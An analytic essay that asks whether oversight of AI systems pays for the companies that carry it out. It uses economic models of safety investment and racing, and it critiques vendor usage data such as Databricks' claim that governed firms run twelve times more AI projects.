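# Is AI oversight a competitive advantage or a cost? What the evidence shows

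## What it means to call oversight a competitive advantage

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does, before and after people start to rely on it, and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. Most companies record this work as an expense, but a growing number of consultancies, software vendors and AI developers say it earns money. They argue that a company with good oversight deploys AI sooner, wins more customers and outperforms rivals that skipped the checks. The claim matters for public policy as well as for budgets, because governments have less reason to require safety measures that pay for themselves.

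Tom Puthiyamadam, who runs the advisory business of the accounting firm Grant Thornton, said in Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* that business leaders who invested in governance are "moving faster because they have the confidence to scale". Vrushali Sawant, a data scientist at the analytics software company SAS, wrote that the companies winning with AI had "realized governance is their competitive advantage". Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a Stanford interview reported by McDowell (2026), "It's actually really good for business to be safe."

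By contrast, an adviser at BCG, another consultancy, says some chief executives call their AI risk management "cumbersome and slow", and agrees that laborious reviews lead business units to abandon good ideas. Everyone quoted so far has something to sell, whether advice, software or Claude itself. They may still be right, but their commercial interest is a reason to state exactly what they are claiming and what would count as evidence for it.

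### Adopters and frontier developers

These statements concern two kinds of organization. Adopters, which include most banks, hospitals and shops, use AI that others have largely built. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable general-purpose models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*, reports that Ryan McManus, who heads the New York chapter of the National Association of Corporate Directors, distinguishes the frontier laboratories, where leaders have called for a slowdown, from the rest of corporate America, which he thinks should speed up. He warns that cautious adopters "have competitors that won't wait".

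An adopter is mainly responsible for its own use of AI, which can lead to a wrong refund, a leaked address or a discriminatory decision. These failures harm its customers, who can complain, sue or leave. A frontier developer's failures can also harm people who never bought anything from it, such as the victims of a cyberattack planned with the help of its model. Economists use the term "externality" for a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction.

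Unlike most adopters, the developer must also decide whether to sell its best product at all. In the Stanford interview, Amodei said Anthropic held back a new class of model because of its potential for cyber warfare, though customers wanted it. Her remark that safety is good for business described the period before that decision. Until recently, she said, safety and revenue were "100% in alignment"; now "the tension is about time". *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, on the "incredible amount of commercial pressure" the company faces, which he says its safety work makes harder to bear.

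### What oversight consists of

Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as answer questions, to handle customer service. The agent will read order records and issue refunds, using a model rented from a frontier developer.

Before launch, staff run the agent through a few thousand past and invented conversations and count errors such as refunds outside policy, made-up delivery dates, and one customer's address given to another. They also try to trick it into paying out and check whether it treats some groups of customers worse than others.

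The team then takes its results to reviewers from the legal, security and customer-service departments. 3BL Media's *Your AI Advantage Will Come From Governance, Not Performance* recommends that such reviewers be able to demand a redesign, delay the launch or reject the project, and that they decide when an employee must approve or override an automated action. The retailer's reviewers might let the agent issue refunds of up to $50 on its own and send anything larger to a person. The article's model is the software company SAP, which assessed 860 proposed uses of AI in 2025, classed 44 percent of them as high-risk and sent those for a further round of assessment.

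Once the agent is live, the system logs every conversation, every record the agent opened and every refund, along with the version of the model that was running. Monitoring software scans the logs for trouble, such as a jump in refunds the day after the developer updated the model, and staff read a sample of them. Somebody on duty has the authority and the technical means to cut the agent off from the refund system, or to switch it off and send customers to human staff.

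An organization's oversight infrastructure is the tools, staff and procedures it uses to test, monitor, approve, record and, if needed, stop its AI systems. Governance is the rules and assigned responsibilities that determine which AI systems people in the organization may use, and how. The $50 limit is a governance rule, which software in the oversight infrastructure enforces. Vendors tend to call both "governance".

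| Step | What it can cost the retailer | What it can save |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staff time, computing, a later launch | Rebuilding a faulty agent after launch |
| Approval | Waiting time, abandoned ideas, income from uses that reviewers reject | Drawn-out arguments over whether to launch; launches that break the law |
| Logging | Storage, and the work of protecting the stored data | Guesswork after an error; lost disputes for want of a record |
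| Monitoring | Salaries, software, false alarms, good answers that a filter blocks | Losses that would grow unseen; human re-checking of every case |
| Shutdown | Standby staff, lost service when someone stops a healthy agent | Most of the damage from a fault that someone catches early |

The delay a review causes depends heavily on its design. BCG's adviser blames delays on procedures that companies wrote when they had two or three AI systems, and recommends a short questionnaire that automatically approves low-risk uses. In the adviser's illustration, a team that submits 20 proposals gets 18 approved immediately. A company can therefore add oversight while shortening its queue.

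Some industry leaders are bothered more by lost performance and refused requests than by delay. PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks* quotes a 2025 memo in which Sergey Brin complained that Google's AI products were "overrun with filters and punts". In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, US War Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department has no customers to lose, lists approval and testing among the barriers to progress and describes a team that can waive requirements not set by statute. Velia Carboni, chief information officer of the appliance maker SharkNinja, has a milder worry. Gerut (2026), in *Let AI go ‘a little bit rogue,’ says SharkNinja CIO*, reports from an executive panel that she keeps guardrails in place but doesn't lead with them when she talks to employees, for fear of damping their creativity.

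Shibani Ahuja of Salesforce, speaking on the same panel, gave the most concrete account of how oversight saves money. Ahuja said that fixed rules around a model now let agents do more of the work, while people spot-check the output instead of redoing it. This kind of oversight saves money by replacing more expensive labour. Deloitte adds that a firm that skips guardrails at the start and fits them later will probably find the process slower and more expensive. McManus cites Ford as a cautionary case. Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras, along with automated quality systems meant to replace veteran engineers, but found that the systems fell short and rehired veterans to train them. McManus says Ford lost time and money on the false start, but doesn't say how much of either, or what earlier checks would have cost.

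### Four claims in one

"Oversight is a competitive advantage" can mean any of these:

1. Association: companies with more oversight put more AI into use.
2. Cause: the oversight is the reason, so that the same company would deploy less, or later, without it.
3. Advantage: oversight gives a company a gain over its rivals that they cannot quickly copy.
4. Sufficiency: because safety pays, frontier developers will invest in enough of it without any law that obliges them to.

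Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Suppose retailers with review boards and monitoring run three times as many AI agents as other retailers. Oversight is then associated with more agents, but the retailers with review boards may simply be the largest, with money for both lawyers and agents. If they abolished their boards, the number of agents might stay the same or rise.

Oversight can speed up deployment without giving a company a competitive advantage. Suppose a retailer launches AI tools earlier because reviewers settle in a week what managers used to argue over for months. If it bought its oversight software off the shelf, its rivals can buy it too. Soon they all launch earlier, none has an edge, and competition passes most of the gain to shoppers. Lee (2026), in *3 ways governance fixes what’s holding AI back*, written for the software vendor ServiceNow, makes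 the stronger claim that governance is becoming "the true source of competitive advantage". To defend that claim, someone would have to identify a part of oversight that is slow to copy, such as experienced reviewers or a reputation built over years.

The largest jump is from saying that oversight is a competitive advantage to saying that the market will therefore produce enough of it. Even if a frontier developer wins lasting business by being safer, it has reason to stop spending on safety once another dollar no longer brings in more than a dollar. That private return leaves out much of the social return, the gain to everyone affected. Daniela Amodei has come fairly close to the sufficiency claim. In WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, she likened Anthropic's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash-test results, and asked why a customer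 would pick a competitor that scores worse on invented facts or harmful content. In WIRED's paraphrase, this makes the market "somewhat self-regulating", which is a much weaker claim than that it regulates itself sufficiently. Her argument is good for faults that the paying customer notices, but much weaker for faults that the customer never suffers, such as a model's willingness to help some other user build a weapon.

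That difference matters a great deal because most of the safety work at frontier developers rests on voluntary commitments, which no law obliges a firm to make or keep. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how a developer plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Only a few jurisdictions have started to turn such practices into legal requirements.

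The stronger of the four claims also don't always imply the weaker ones. A vendor that launches late but has a reputation for caution might win over nervous hospitals, so oversight would give it an advantage while slowing deployment. Oversight might also repay its cost by preventing one expensive failure, even if it did nothing for speed or sales. Evidence that reviews slow projects down would therefore refute Puthiyamadam's claim about speed, but it wouldn't settle whether the reviews were worth having.

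### Telling cause from association

Most of the published argument moves from association to cause, and that step can go wrong in several familiar ways.

A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who joined them, not from what joining did. Members of running clubs have healthier hearts than their neighbours, partly because people with healthy hearts are more likely to join. Buyers of AI governance software are similarly self-selected, since a firm with no plans for AI has no use for the product.

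Oversight and commercial success can rise together because a third factor, which statisticians call a confounder, drives both, just as age gives children both bigger feet and better reading. Company size is the obvious confounder in comparisons of adopters, but confounders are harder to spot among developers. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, calls safety a persuasive selling point with businesses, and reports that Salesforce's customers in finance and health care pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure. Yet Kahn also writes that Claude won business customers largely by outperforming its rivals at tasks they cared about, especially coding. If a gifted research staff produces both safer models and better code, sales will rise alongside safety even if no buyer considers safety. Anthropic's executives told Kahn that Claude's reliability and safety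 are almost inseparable. If so, sales figures alone can't show which of them customers paid for.

In reverse causation, the supposed outcome produces the supposed cause. People who see a doctor every week are sicker than people who don't, but they go because they are sick. BCG's adviser describes chief executives who are rapidly deploying AI agents across their companies with no idea how to manage the risk. An executive in that position then buys oversight. Anyone who surveys the company a year later will find both wide deployment and good oversight, and may well conclude that the oversight led to the deployment.

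Researchers can sometimes avoid all of these problems with a natural experiment, in which an event or rule treats similar people or firms differently for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Where the school year starts on 1 September, a child born on 31 August may begin school a year before a child born the next day. The two are otherwise much alike, so comparing many such pairs shows the effect of starting early. A law that required AI audits only of companies with more than 250 employees would allow a similar comparison, because a firm with 255 employees hardly differs from one with 245.

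Ranked by how well they separate cause from association, the kinds of evidence run as follows, strongest first.

1. Randomized experiments, in which chance decides who gets the oversight. With enough participants, chance spreads size, ambition and everything else evenly between the groups.
2. Natural experiments, which come close to that standard when the rule really has nothing to do with the firms' prospects.
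3. Comparisons over time between firms that adopted a safety measure and similar firms that did not. Researchers can match firms on what they have measured, such as size and sector, but seldom on the quality of management.
4. Snapshots of usage data or survey answers. The software industry's twelvefold figure, which compares AI projects at firms with and without governance tools, belongs here.
5. Opinions and stories, including executives' own accounts of what sped them up or slowed them down.

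EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reviews several snapshot surveys of executives and notes that they do not show that governance speeds deployment. The weakest evidence includes some very neat stories. Sawant's post for SAS describes two unnamed companies that launch customer-service systems. One rushes and is rebuilding from scratch six months later, while the other spends three extra weeks on checks and has expanded into three new markets.

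Evidence can rank high on this list without being relevant to AI oversight. Someone who relies on a randomized trial of factory inspections knows that the inspections caused the result, but must still argue that overseeing an AI agent is similar enough for the result to apply. Surveys of AI executives are directly about AI, but they provide weak evidence of cause. Engineers can isolate a safeguard's effect exactly by running the same model with and without it, but they measure that effect in seconds and refusals, which are only distantly related to profit. Economic theory isn't on the list because it contains no measurements, but economists use it to work out when a profit-seeking firm would pay for safety and at what point it would stop.

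## Economic theory of when safety spending pays the firm

How much a profit-seeking firm spends on safety depends on how much of the benefit goes to the firm rather than to other people. Economic models show how far that spending can fall short of what is best for the public, and how competition, reputation and regulation change it.

### Five ways to earn the money back

The retailer with the refund agent could recover its spending on oversight through less rework, fewer or smaller accidents, buyers' trust, faster approval of the next agent, and the confidence to delegate more. To illustrate the value of delegation, suppose employees re-check all 100,000 refunds a month at $2 each. If monitoring is good enough for them to check only one in twenty, the retailer saves $190,000 a month.

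The firm keeps almost all the gains from less rework, faster approval and wider delegation, so it has good reason to pursue them without any law. Avoided accidents benefit both the firm and the people it would have hurt. The benefits of trust are also partly shared. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust in AI and impede its adoption. A retailer whose agent leaks addresses may put shoppers off every retailer's agent, and a careful retailer can't charge its rivals for protecting their reputation.

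### A firm that bears a tenth of the harm

Suppose a firm could cause an accident that does $1,000 million of harm. If it spends x million dollars on safety, the probability of the accident is 0.1/(1 + x). With no spending, the risk is 10 percent. The first million lowers it to 5 percent, and each further million reduces it by less than the one before.

If the firm must pay for all the harm, its expected cost in millions of dollars is

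x + 100/(1 + x),

where the first term is the safety budget and the second is the probability of the accident times the harm. This cost is lowest when (1 + x)² = 100, so the best x is 9. The risk falls to 1 percent. The firm's expected cost is $19 million, compared with $100 million if it had done nothing.

Suppose the firm bears only a tenth of the harm, perhaps because most victims can't trace their losses to it, or because it would go bankrupt after paying the first $100 million. Its expected cost becomes x + 10/(1 + x), and its best x drops to about 2.16, which leaves the risk near 3.2 percent.

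Safety spending still pays for this firm. It lowers the firm's expected cost from $10 million to $5.3 million, a saving of about $4.7 million. Another million dollars of safety spending would prevent about $7.6 million of expected harm, but the firm won't spend it because only $0.76 million of that harm would have fallen on the firm.

| Share of the harm the firm bears | Its best spending | Remaining risk | Its saving compared with spending nothing | Expected cost to everyone, safety budget included |
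|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $9 million | 1% | $81 million | $19 million |
| Half | $6.1 million | 1.4% | $36.9 million | $20.2 million |
| A tenth | $2.2 million | 3.2% | $4.7 million | $33.8 million |
| A hundredth | Nothing | 10% | Nothing | $100 million |

If a law required the firm that bears a tenth of the harm to spend the full $9 million, the firm's expected cost would be $10 million, the same as with no safety spending. Everyone together would be $14.8 million better off, but the firm would lose its entire saving. It could therefore lobby against the law while still truthfully saying that safety is good for business.

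The other routes reduce the danger by making safety more profitable, but the firm still spends too little unless the side benefits cover the full cost of each further dollar. Suppose every million dollars of safety spending also saves half a million in rework. The firm that bears a tenth of the harm now spends about $3.5 million, and its risk falls to 2.2 percent. But the savings also raise the best level of spending for society to $13.1 million, which would cut the risk to 0.7 percent. The firm's risk is still about three times that.

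The numbers in the table are invented, and nobody knows the true shares for AI. A company using an AI agent that mishandles refunds probably belongs near the top, while a frontier developer whose model helps someone attack a hospital may belong near the bottom.

### Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain

Adopters and developers also affect each other's spending, because one buys from the other. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a single provider that rents a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which costs the agency money or reputation. Events unfold in four steps:

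1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its fee.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to pay for itself.
4. The firms choose how much to sell, and the market sets their prices.

A firm's cost per unit sold is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety data behind its chatbot and a is the cost with a perfectly trained model. The term b is the extra cost from accidents when the model has had only baseline training, and β measures how quickly more data reduces it. If β is one half, a firm must quadruple the data to halve the extra cost. If β is 1, the curve has the same shape as the accident curve in the worked example.

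The total n combines the firm's own data with the provider's. Tsoy gives the provider's data less weight because general training examples suit a travel agency less well than its own records do.

Tsoy solves the model backwards, from step 4 to step 1. At step 3, each firm adds data until the last item saves only as much as it costs. The total it aims for is

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of an item of data and A is the profit the firm gains for each dollar it cuts from its unit cost. If the provider has already supplied part of that total, the firm tops it up. If the provider has supplied all of it, the firm adds nothing.

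Competition affects safety spending through A. When one agency lowers its costs, it can sell more and take customers from the others. The agency counts those customers as a gain, although they have only moved within the industry. Because every agency reasons this way, together they spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profit. By Tsoy's formulas, if five firms sell moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a cost cut is worth 2.3 times as much to a firm that makes it alone as to a firm whose rivals all make the same cut. With β at 1, the firms aim for about 1.5 times the amount of safety data that would maximize industry profit.

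That is more than shareholders would collectively choose, but not necessarily too much for the public. Tsoy adds consumers' gains from the market to industry profit and finds that, by this measure, firms overinvest only if competition is fairly intense. The measure still leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers. Adding rivals doesn't always make products safer, because each extra competitor shrinks the others' sales, and a firm that sells less saves less by making its chatbot safer.

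The provider's position is worse because it pays for safety training at step 1 but recovers the money only through fees negotiated at step 2, after the money is spent. The two sides then split the gain from using the model according to their bargaining power. With equal power and a flat subscription, the provider collects 50 cents of every dollar its training is worth to its customers. It therefore stops when another dollar spent on training would still be worth two dollars to them. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid for more training, but each negotiates separately, and they have no way to arrange this through the bargaining.

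Tsoy concludes only that the provider may invest too little in safety. Competition makes each firm value safety more than the industry as a whole does, and the fees firms pay the provider partly reflect that extra value, which can offset the shortfall. As long as the firms do some training themselves, they also make up whatever the provider leaves out. The chatbots are then just as safe but cost more, because every firm repeats work that the provider could have done once for all of them.

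Having a regulator move part of the firms' existing liability to the provider doesn't help much either, because the provider raises its fees to match and nobody's safety spending changes.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and studies only smaller errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, which more training data can steadily reduce. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety data never makes a model less useful. Some safety measures do involve an alignment tax, AI researchers' term for the capability, speed or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. The firms in the model invest in safety because accidents cost them money. That motive would be much weaker for a disaster that mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the travel agency or its supplier, so the finding that competition encourages safety does not extend to such disasters.

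### What happens when rivals copy

The same formulas show how much a firm loses when rivals copy its safety practice. Suppose one of the five agencies finds a way of monitoring its chatbot that cuts the cost of errors, and the other four then adopt it. All five now have lower costs, and competition pushes prices down. In Tsoy's model, a cost cut worth $100 to one firm alone is worth about $43 to each of the five once they all have it, or about $20 if their products are almost identical.

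The agency is still better off than if nobody had discovered the method, but it has lost its lead. Monitoring is now an ordinary cost of staying in business, and the agency can't drop it because it would then be the only one with high costs.

Easy copying helps existing practices spread quickly, but it also gives firms less reason to develop better ones. A developer that pays for a new way to test models bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit if its rivals are using the method a month later.

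### Hidden quality and reputation

A reputation for safety is slower to copy, because a rival needs time to earn it. Reputation matters most where buyers can't judge a product before they pay for it. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used the example of second-hand cars to explain this problem.

In a version of his example, owners' valuations of their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. Only the owner knows how good a particular car is. At a price of $1,000, owners who value their cars above $1,000 refuse to sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price falls, more of the better cars leave the market, and the average remaining car is still worth less to buyers than the new price. No cars sell at any price, although every car is worth more to a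 buyer than to its owner.

Applied to AI models, Akerlof's used-car argument implies that a developer that spends heavily on safety that buyers cannot see must charge the same as one that spent nothing. Akerlof noted that the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group, because it raises the average quality that buyers expect, so the private return is lower than the social return.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked whether the prospect of repeat business can keep sellers honest without courts. In their model, a seller who cheats one customer loses all of them, because buyers immediately tell each other. Even then, a seller loses nothing by cheating if the price only covers the cost of good quality, because future sales would bring no profit. Sellers stay honest only if the price includes a premium, and the premiums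 they expect to earn in future are worth more than the one-time gain from passing off cheap goods as good ones.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large the premium must be. The price of a good product has to equal

its cost + r × (its cost − the cost of the worst product that sellers can legally offer),

where r is the interest rate over the time buyers take to discover the quality. Suppose the good product costs $100 to make, the worst costs $60, buyers find out after a year, and interest is 10 percent. The price must be $104. By cheating, the seller would save $40 once and lose $4 a year for ever, which at 10 percent interest is worth the same $40.

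A newcomer has no reputation, so it must sell its first $100 product for $60 and recover the loss at $4 a year. An established seller has a reputation that rivals can't quickly copy, but it has already paid to build it. In Shapiro's model, the premium exactly repays that cost, so the firm makes no extra profit over its lifetime.

This mechanism works less well for safety. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of quality that buyers find hard to detect even after purchase. Suppose buyers have only a 1 percent chance each year of discovering whether a product is safe. By his formula, the $100 product must then sell for $500 to keep its maker from switching to the cheap version. Few buyers would pay that much, so most sellers would probably offer the cheap version.

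A legal minimum would help by reducing the gain from cheating. If the worst legal product cost $80 to make instead of $60, the necessary price would fall from $500 to $300, though buyers who wanted the $60 product would lose out. Independent testing also helps, by letting buyers discover cheating sooner.

Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, adds that the reputational reward for quality always comes late. Sellers who set their quality permanently choose a lower level than they would if buyers could see quality.

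Reputation should therefore give the retailer a fairly good incentive to spend on safety for its refund agent, whose mistakes customers notice within days, but it should give developers a poor incentive to prevent rare failures of frontier models, which may not show up for years.

### When safety costs time

Taking precautions can also make a frontier developer lose the race to a competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

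A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it wins, which with n equal teams is one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

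s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1.

With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80 percent. If two teams halve their enmity, they choose complete safety and the risk disappears. Information increases the risk. When two fully hostile teams can see each other's capabilities, it rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the risk too, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

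These results rest on strong assumptions. The first team to finish wins everything, every precaution slows a team down, and teams choose their level of safety only once. The model has no customers, so no team can win business by being trusted. It applies best to safety measures that delay a developer, which is where Daniela Amodei said Anthropic now feels the tension.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that race for a prize but share the harm that racing can cause. Each laboratory chooses how much computing power to devote to making models more capable, and considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates. In Gan's illustration, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint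 payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so neither is a measurement. Gan also tuned the model so that the laboratories would race at that speed. The model's more useful finding is that if one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would under a common rule.

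Self-interest doesn't always lead to a race, though. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Danger arises when the leader's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the danger is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and two purely selfish firms can sustain a pause while safety research catches up. If the danger is low, they race, and at intermediate levels either outcome is possible.

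Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and his co-authors, by contrast, found that information about rivals was dangerous. The results differ because their teams choose only once and can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to decide how much risk to take, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and react.

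Even so, the firms in this model protect only their own future profits. A risk too small to make them slow down could still be far larger than the public would accept.

### Porter's hypothesis

So far, every firm has known which safety measures would pay. If that were true of real companies, nobody would need to persuade them to buy profitable oversight. Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued that companies often miss such opportunities, and that regulation can push them into finding them. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, made the case for pollution rules. Economists distinguish two forms of the hypothesis:

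- The weak form is that well-designed regulation leads firms to innovate. The innovation may recover some of the cost of complying, but not necessarily all of it.
- The strong form is that the innovation more than repays the cost, so that regulated firms become more competitive than they would have been without the rule.

One of their cases is the Robbins Company, a jewellery maker in Massachusetts that faced closure for breaking its wastewater permits. A conventional treatment plant would have cost about $500,000. Robbins instead spent $220,000 on a system that cleaned and reused its water, which saved more than $115,000 a year and improved the plating. The system paid for itself in under two years, yet the company invested in it only when it was in trouble with the regulator.

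The standard objection is that firms would already have made any investment that pays for itself. Porter and van der Linde reply that managers miss some of these investments because they have limited attention and poor information, and because their personal incentives often differ from the company's. They point to a US government programme that advised volunteer firms on saving energy. Nearly 80 percent of the lighting projects paid for themselves within two years, but the firms had not carried them out before they joined.

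This evidence makes it plausible that firms overlook some profitable savings. It doesn't show how many, since Porter and van der Linde relied on case studies and acknowledged that nobody had made a broad count. Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports a sharp reply from the economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney, who compared national spending on pollution control of $102 billion in 1992 with estimated offsets of less than $2 billion. On those figures, the strong form of the hypothesis fails for regulation as a whole, even if it holds for Robbins. The dispute inspired two decades of research, according to *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013), and the section on studies from other industries covers the tests of the hypothesis.

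For AI, the argument is most plausible among adopters, many of which are new to the technology and may well overlook cheap ways to prevent errors. It applies less to harms that fall on third parties, because preventing them may not save the firm any money.

Regulation can also raise profits without any innovation. In Tsoy's model, a moderate minimum standard for the provider increases the combined profit of the whole chain, as long as the travel agencies still pay for some safety training themselves. The provider does more of the training once for everybody, so each agency does less of its own. The provider earns less than it would without the standard, and it leaves the market if the standard is too strict.

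## Vendor usage data and the twelvefold claim

In theory, faster approval and wider delegation can repay a company's spending on oversight. The best-known figure on whether they do so in practice comes from Databricks, whose software platform other companies use to store data and build AI systems. Databricks, which sells AI governance and evaluation tools, reported in *State of AI Agents* (January 2026) that companies using AI governance put 12 times more AI projects into production, meaning real use rather than trials. For companies using evaluation tools, which test the quality of an AI system's output, the figure was nearly 6 times.

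### What Databricks counted

The figures come from platform usage records from more than 20,000 customers, mostly between November 2024 and October 2025. These customers range from start-ups to very large companies and include over 60 percent of the Fortune 500. They are mainly AI adopters, so the figures have little bearing on frontier developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026), the data cannot be statistically generalized to all businesses, though Craig Wiley, who runs AI products at Databricks, said the customer base was large enough for them to be broadly meaningful.

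In a three-paragraph methodology note, Databricks gives the dates, describes the customers and explains that it measured usage by the number of "active, engaged customers". It does not define "using AI governance" or "in production", so a project in production might be a chatbot that serves thousands of shoppers a day or a model that somebody put online and forgot about. Databricks also does not publish the averages behind the ratio, which could be 12 projects against 1 or 1,200 against 100.

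The note also doesn't mention any adjustment for company size or industry, and both could matter a lot. Technology companies on the platform built nearly four times as many multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents share a job, as companies in any other industry. If technology companies also buy more governance tools, part of the twelvefold gap reflects differences between them and companies in other industries.

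Another likely confounder is how much of its AI work a customer does on Databricks. A company that has moved all its AI there will have many projects on the platform and use many of its tools, while one that is only trying it out will have few projects there and use few tools, even if it runs fifty carefully monitored projects on another provider's cloud.

Databricks offers the two figures as an answer to how companies can get AI out of the trial stage, and cites an estimate that 95 percent of generative AI pilots never reach production. But it counted the projects that reached production, not the share of pilots that did. Suppose one company launches 12 of its 100 pilots and another launches 1 of its 5. The first has 12 times as many live projects but a lower success rate, 12 percent compared with 20 percent.

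### What the governance product does

The report names AI Gateway as the company's governance product. Databricks' *Mosaic AI Gateway introduction* describes it as a service that customers attach to a "model serving endpoint", the address to which an application sends its requests for a model. During its preview, the product had these features:

| Feature | What it does | Price in preview |
|---|---|---|
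| Permissions and rate limits | Control who can use a model, and how much | Free |
| Payload logging | Records requests and responses | Paid |
| Usage tracking | Records the amount of use and its cost | Paid |
| Guardrails | Block harmful content and detect personal data | Paid |
| Fallbacks | Reduce outages | Free |
| Traffic splitting | Spreads requests across several models | Free |

Permissions, logging and guardrails are part of oversight infrastructure. Fallbacks and traffic splitting mostly keep a busy service running, and usage tracking helps explain the bill. A retailer whose agent handles a thousand conversations an hour would want those last three even if it had no interest in safety. It would probably want the logs too, since Databricks' *Monitor served models using AI Gateway-enabled inference tables* recommends them for fixing faults, checking quality and building training data.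 Companies with live systems therefore have good reasons besides safety to turn the product on, while a company with no endpoint cannot use it.

Some customers may have become users without making any decision about governance. Programmers can put an agent online with the deploy() command. Databricks' *Deploy an agent for generative AI application*, from the period the report covers, says this command also turns on logging through AI Gateway. Microsoft's *Deploy an agent for generative AI applications*, written for customers who run Databricks on Microsoft's cloud, confirms that this happened by default for the main types of agent.

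If Databricks counted those customers, a company became a user of governance by launching an agent. Databricks may have left them out, since its report refers to companies that "actively use AI governance," but the report doesn't explain what "actively" means. The figure for evaluation tools could have a similar problem. Databricks' more recent *Deploy an agent for AI applications (Model Serving)* describes agents that connect to evaluation and monitoring automatically when they go live.

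The product was also new. Databricks (2025) announced its general release on 11 June 2025, more than seven months into the year the data covers. Companies that try unfinished features are probably among the keenest AI builders, with or without governance. The report also cites "7x investments in AI governance and security" since January 2025, but this figure counts customers using AI Gateway, and some of its features are free.

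According to Microsoft's *Configure AI Gateway on model serving endpoints*, most changes to the settings take effect in 20 to 40 seconds. Rivals can switch on the same features just as fast, so even a real gain in speed would give a company little competitive advantage.

### How a useless tool can look twelve times better

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 100 are large and have 22 live AI projects each, and the other 900 are small and have one each. A vendor sells a governance tool that has no effect on how many projects a company has. Large companies have compliance departments and bigger budgets, so 90 percent of them buy it, compared with 5 percent of the small ones.

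| | Buyers | Buyers' projects | Non-buyers | Non-buyers' projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 90 | 1,980 | 10 | 220 |
| Small companies | 45 | 45 | 855 | 855 |
| All companies | 135 | 2,025 | 865 | 1,075 |
| Average per company | | 15.0 | | 1.24 |

Buyers average 12 times as many projects as non-buyers, but the whole gap is a selection effect. Among large companies, buyers and non-buyers average exactly the same number of projects, and the same is true among small companies.

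A harmful tool can produce the same result. Suppose a large company would launch 30 projects without the tool and a small one would launch 1, and the tool reduces every buyer's projects by a fifth. Large buyers then average 24 projects and small buyers 0.8. Buyers as a group average 16.3 and non-buyers 1.34, again a ratio of about 12.

Large companies could be more likely to use the tool even if they were no more interested in governance than small ones. Suppose again that the tool is useless, and that there is a 10 percent chance that an engineer switches it on for any given live project, whatever the company. If a single project is enough to count the company as a user, a company with one project has a 10 percent chance of being counted, and a company with 22 has a chance of 1 − 0.9²², or about 90 percent. Users then average about nine times as many projects as non-users, only because companies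 with more projects have more opportunities to become users.

Nobody outside Databricks can tell how much of its figure arose in these ways. But a twelvefold gap could appear whether the tool speeds up deployment, has no effect or slows it down, so the number alone is very weak evidence that governance speeds up deployment.
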